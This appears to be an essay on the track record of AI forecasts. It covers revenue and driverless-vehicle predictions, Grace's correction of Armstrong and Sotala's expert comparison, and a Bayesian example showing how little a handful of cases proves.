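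The pattern holds, but the revenue forecast is a serious exception. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, though Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have produced only $19.2 billion. The forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

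Software that anybody can buy with a credit card can earn money quickly. AI in taxis and hospitals needs machinery, permits and someone to hold responsible. Whether an AI product needs permission may therefore explain the record better than whether a forecast was about ability or use. But it is easy to find a distinction that fits a dozen cases after the event, so this one should count for little until it has correctly predicted new cases.

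The two rows also come from different people. Panels of researchers and superforecasters made most of the forecasts about tests, while the heads of companies raising money for driverless cars made the worst forecasts about those cars. The researchers in the 2016 survey were much more cautious. They expected machines to drive lorries as well as humans do by 2027 and to do a shop assistant's job by 2031. Aurora began running driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, so the 2027 forecast may turn out to be fairly good. The overestimates of practical use may therefore come from people selling the technology rather than from experts.

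The choice of tests also biases the first row. Researchers build a new test when current programs fail it and they think later ones might pass, so tests tend to measure abilities that are about to improve. Forecasting contests rarely include skills that have not improved in twenty years.

The Institute's panel has made forecasts of AI use that could settle some of this. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, use 7% of the country's electricity and provide daily companionship for 15% of adults. Most of the panelists are not selling AI, and their forecasts can be checked in four years.

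### Are experts better than anybody else?

Until 2016, the standard view was that experts' forecasts about AI were not accurate. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They concluded that experts' predictions contradicted each other and looked no different from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast in both groups was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Many people cited this as proof that AI researchers knew no more about the subject than journalists did.

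Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake. The published data had no column that separated experts from non-experts. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or a philosophical argument, and someone had apparently read it as a list of the experts. It marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper.

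As a result, Brooks, Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups, as experts when they gave no reasons and as non-experts when they did. This overlap helps explain why the groups looked alike. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. He pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their spreadsheet.

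Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everybody else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a great deal. Futurists and people working on general AI are the most likely to put AI about twenty years away, while only about a quarter of other AI researchers' predictions fall in that range. But Armstrong described the data as incredibly sparse, and Muehlhauser found that the collection relies heavily on a few circles of people. It also seems to include the whole 1972 survey, which had 67 respondents, as one prediction.

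A difference between groups doesn't show which is more accurate either. Most of the predicted dates haven't arrived, and a prediction of 75 years can't be proved wrong for a long time. The finding that experts contradict each other still stands, because it didn't depend on the misread column. If one respected researcher says 15 years and another says 80, at least one is far off. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases and again judged experts overconfident, though they thought explicit models did better than unaided judgement.

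### How little one history proves

Suppose a reader wants to know whether AI experts tend to forecast too late, so that most results arrive before they expect. She starts with even odds that they have this tendency and 80% of results arrive early, or that they don't and half arrive early. She looks at five famous cases. Results in Go, MATH, MMLU and the mathematics olympiad came earlier than expected, and driverless taxis came later.

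She revises her odds by working out how likely her observations were under each of the two views, then dividing the first likelihood by the sum of both. The result depends on how many separate pieces of evidence she thinks she has.

| How she counts the cases | If experts lean late | If they don't | Belief that they lean late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent results, four early | 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082 | 0.5⁵ = 0.031 | 72% |
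| One early result | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| One early result and one late | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 39% |

Even if all five are independent, she moves only from 50% to 72%. If they count as only one early result because they share a single cause, the unexpected success of large neural networks, she reaches 62%. But driverless taxis had separate problems. If she counts them as a separate late result and merges only the other four, she ends at 39% and should think it more likely than not that experts have no lean.

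She also chose the cases after learning how they turned out, and people remember the olympiad better than they remember *Angry Birds*. She would learn more from a laundry robot that beat its forecast than from language models passing another test early, which would hardly change her figure because it would repeat evidence she already has.
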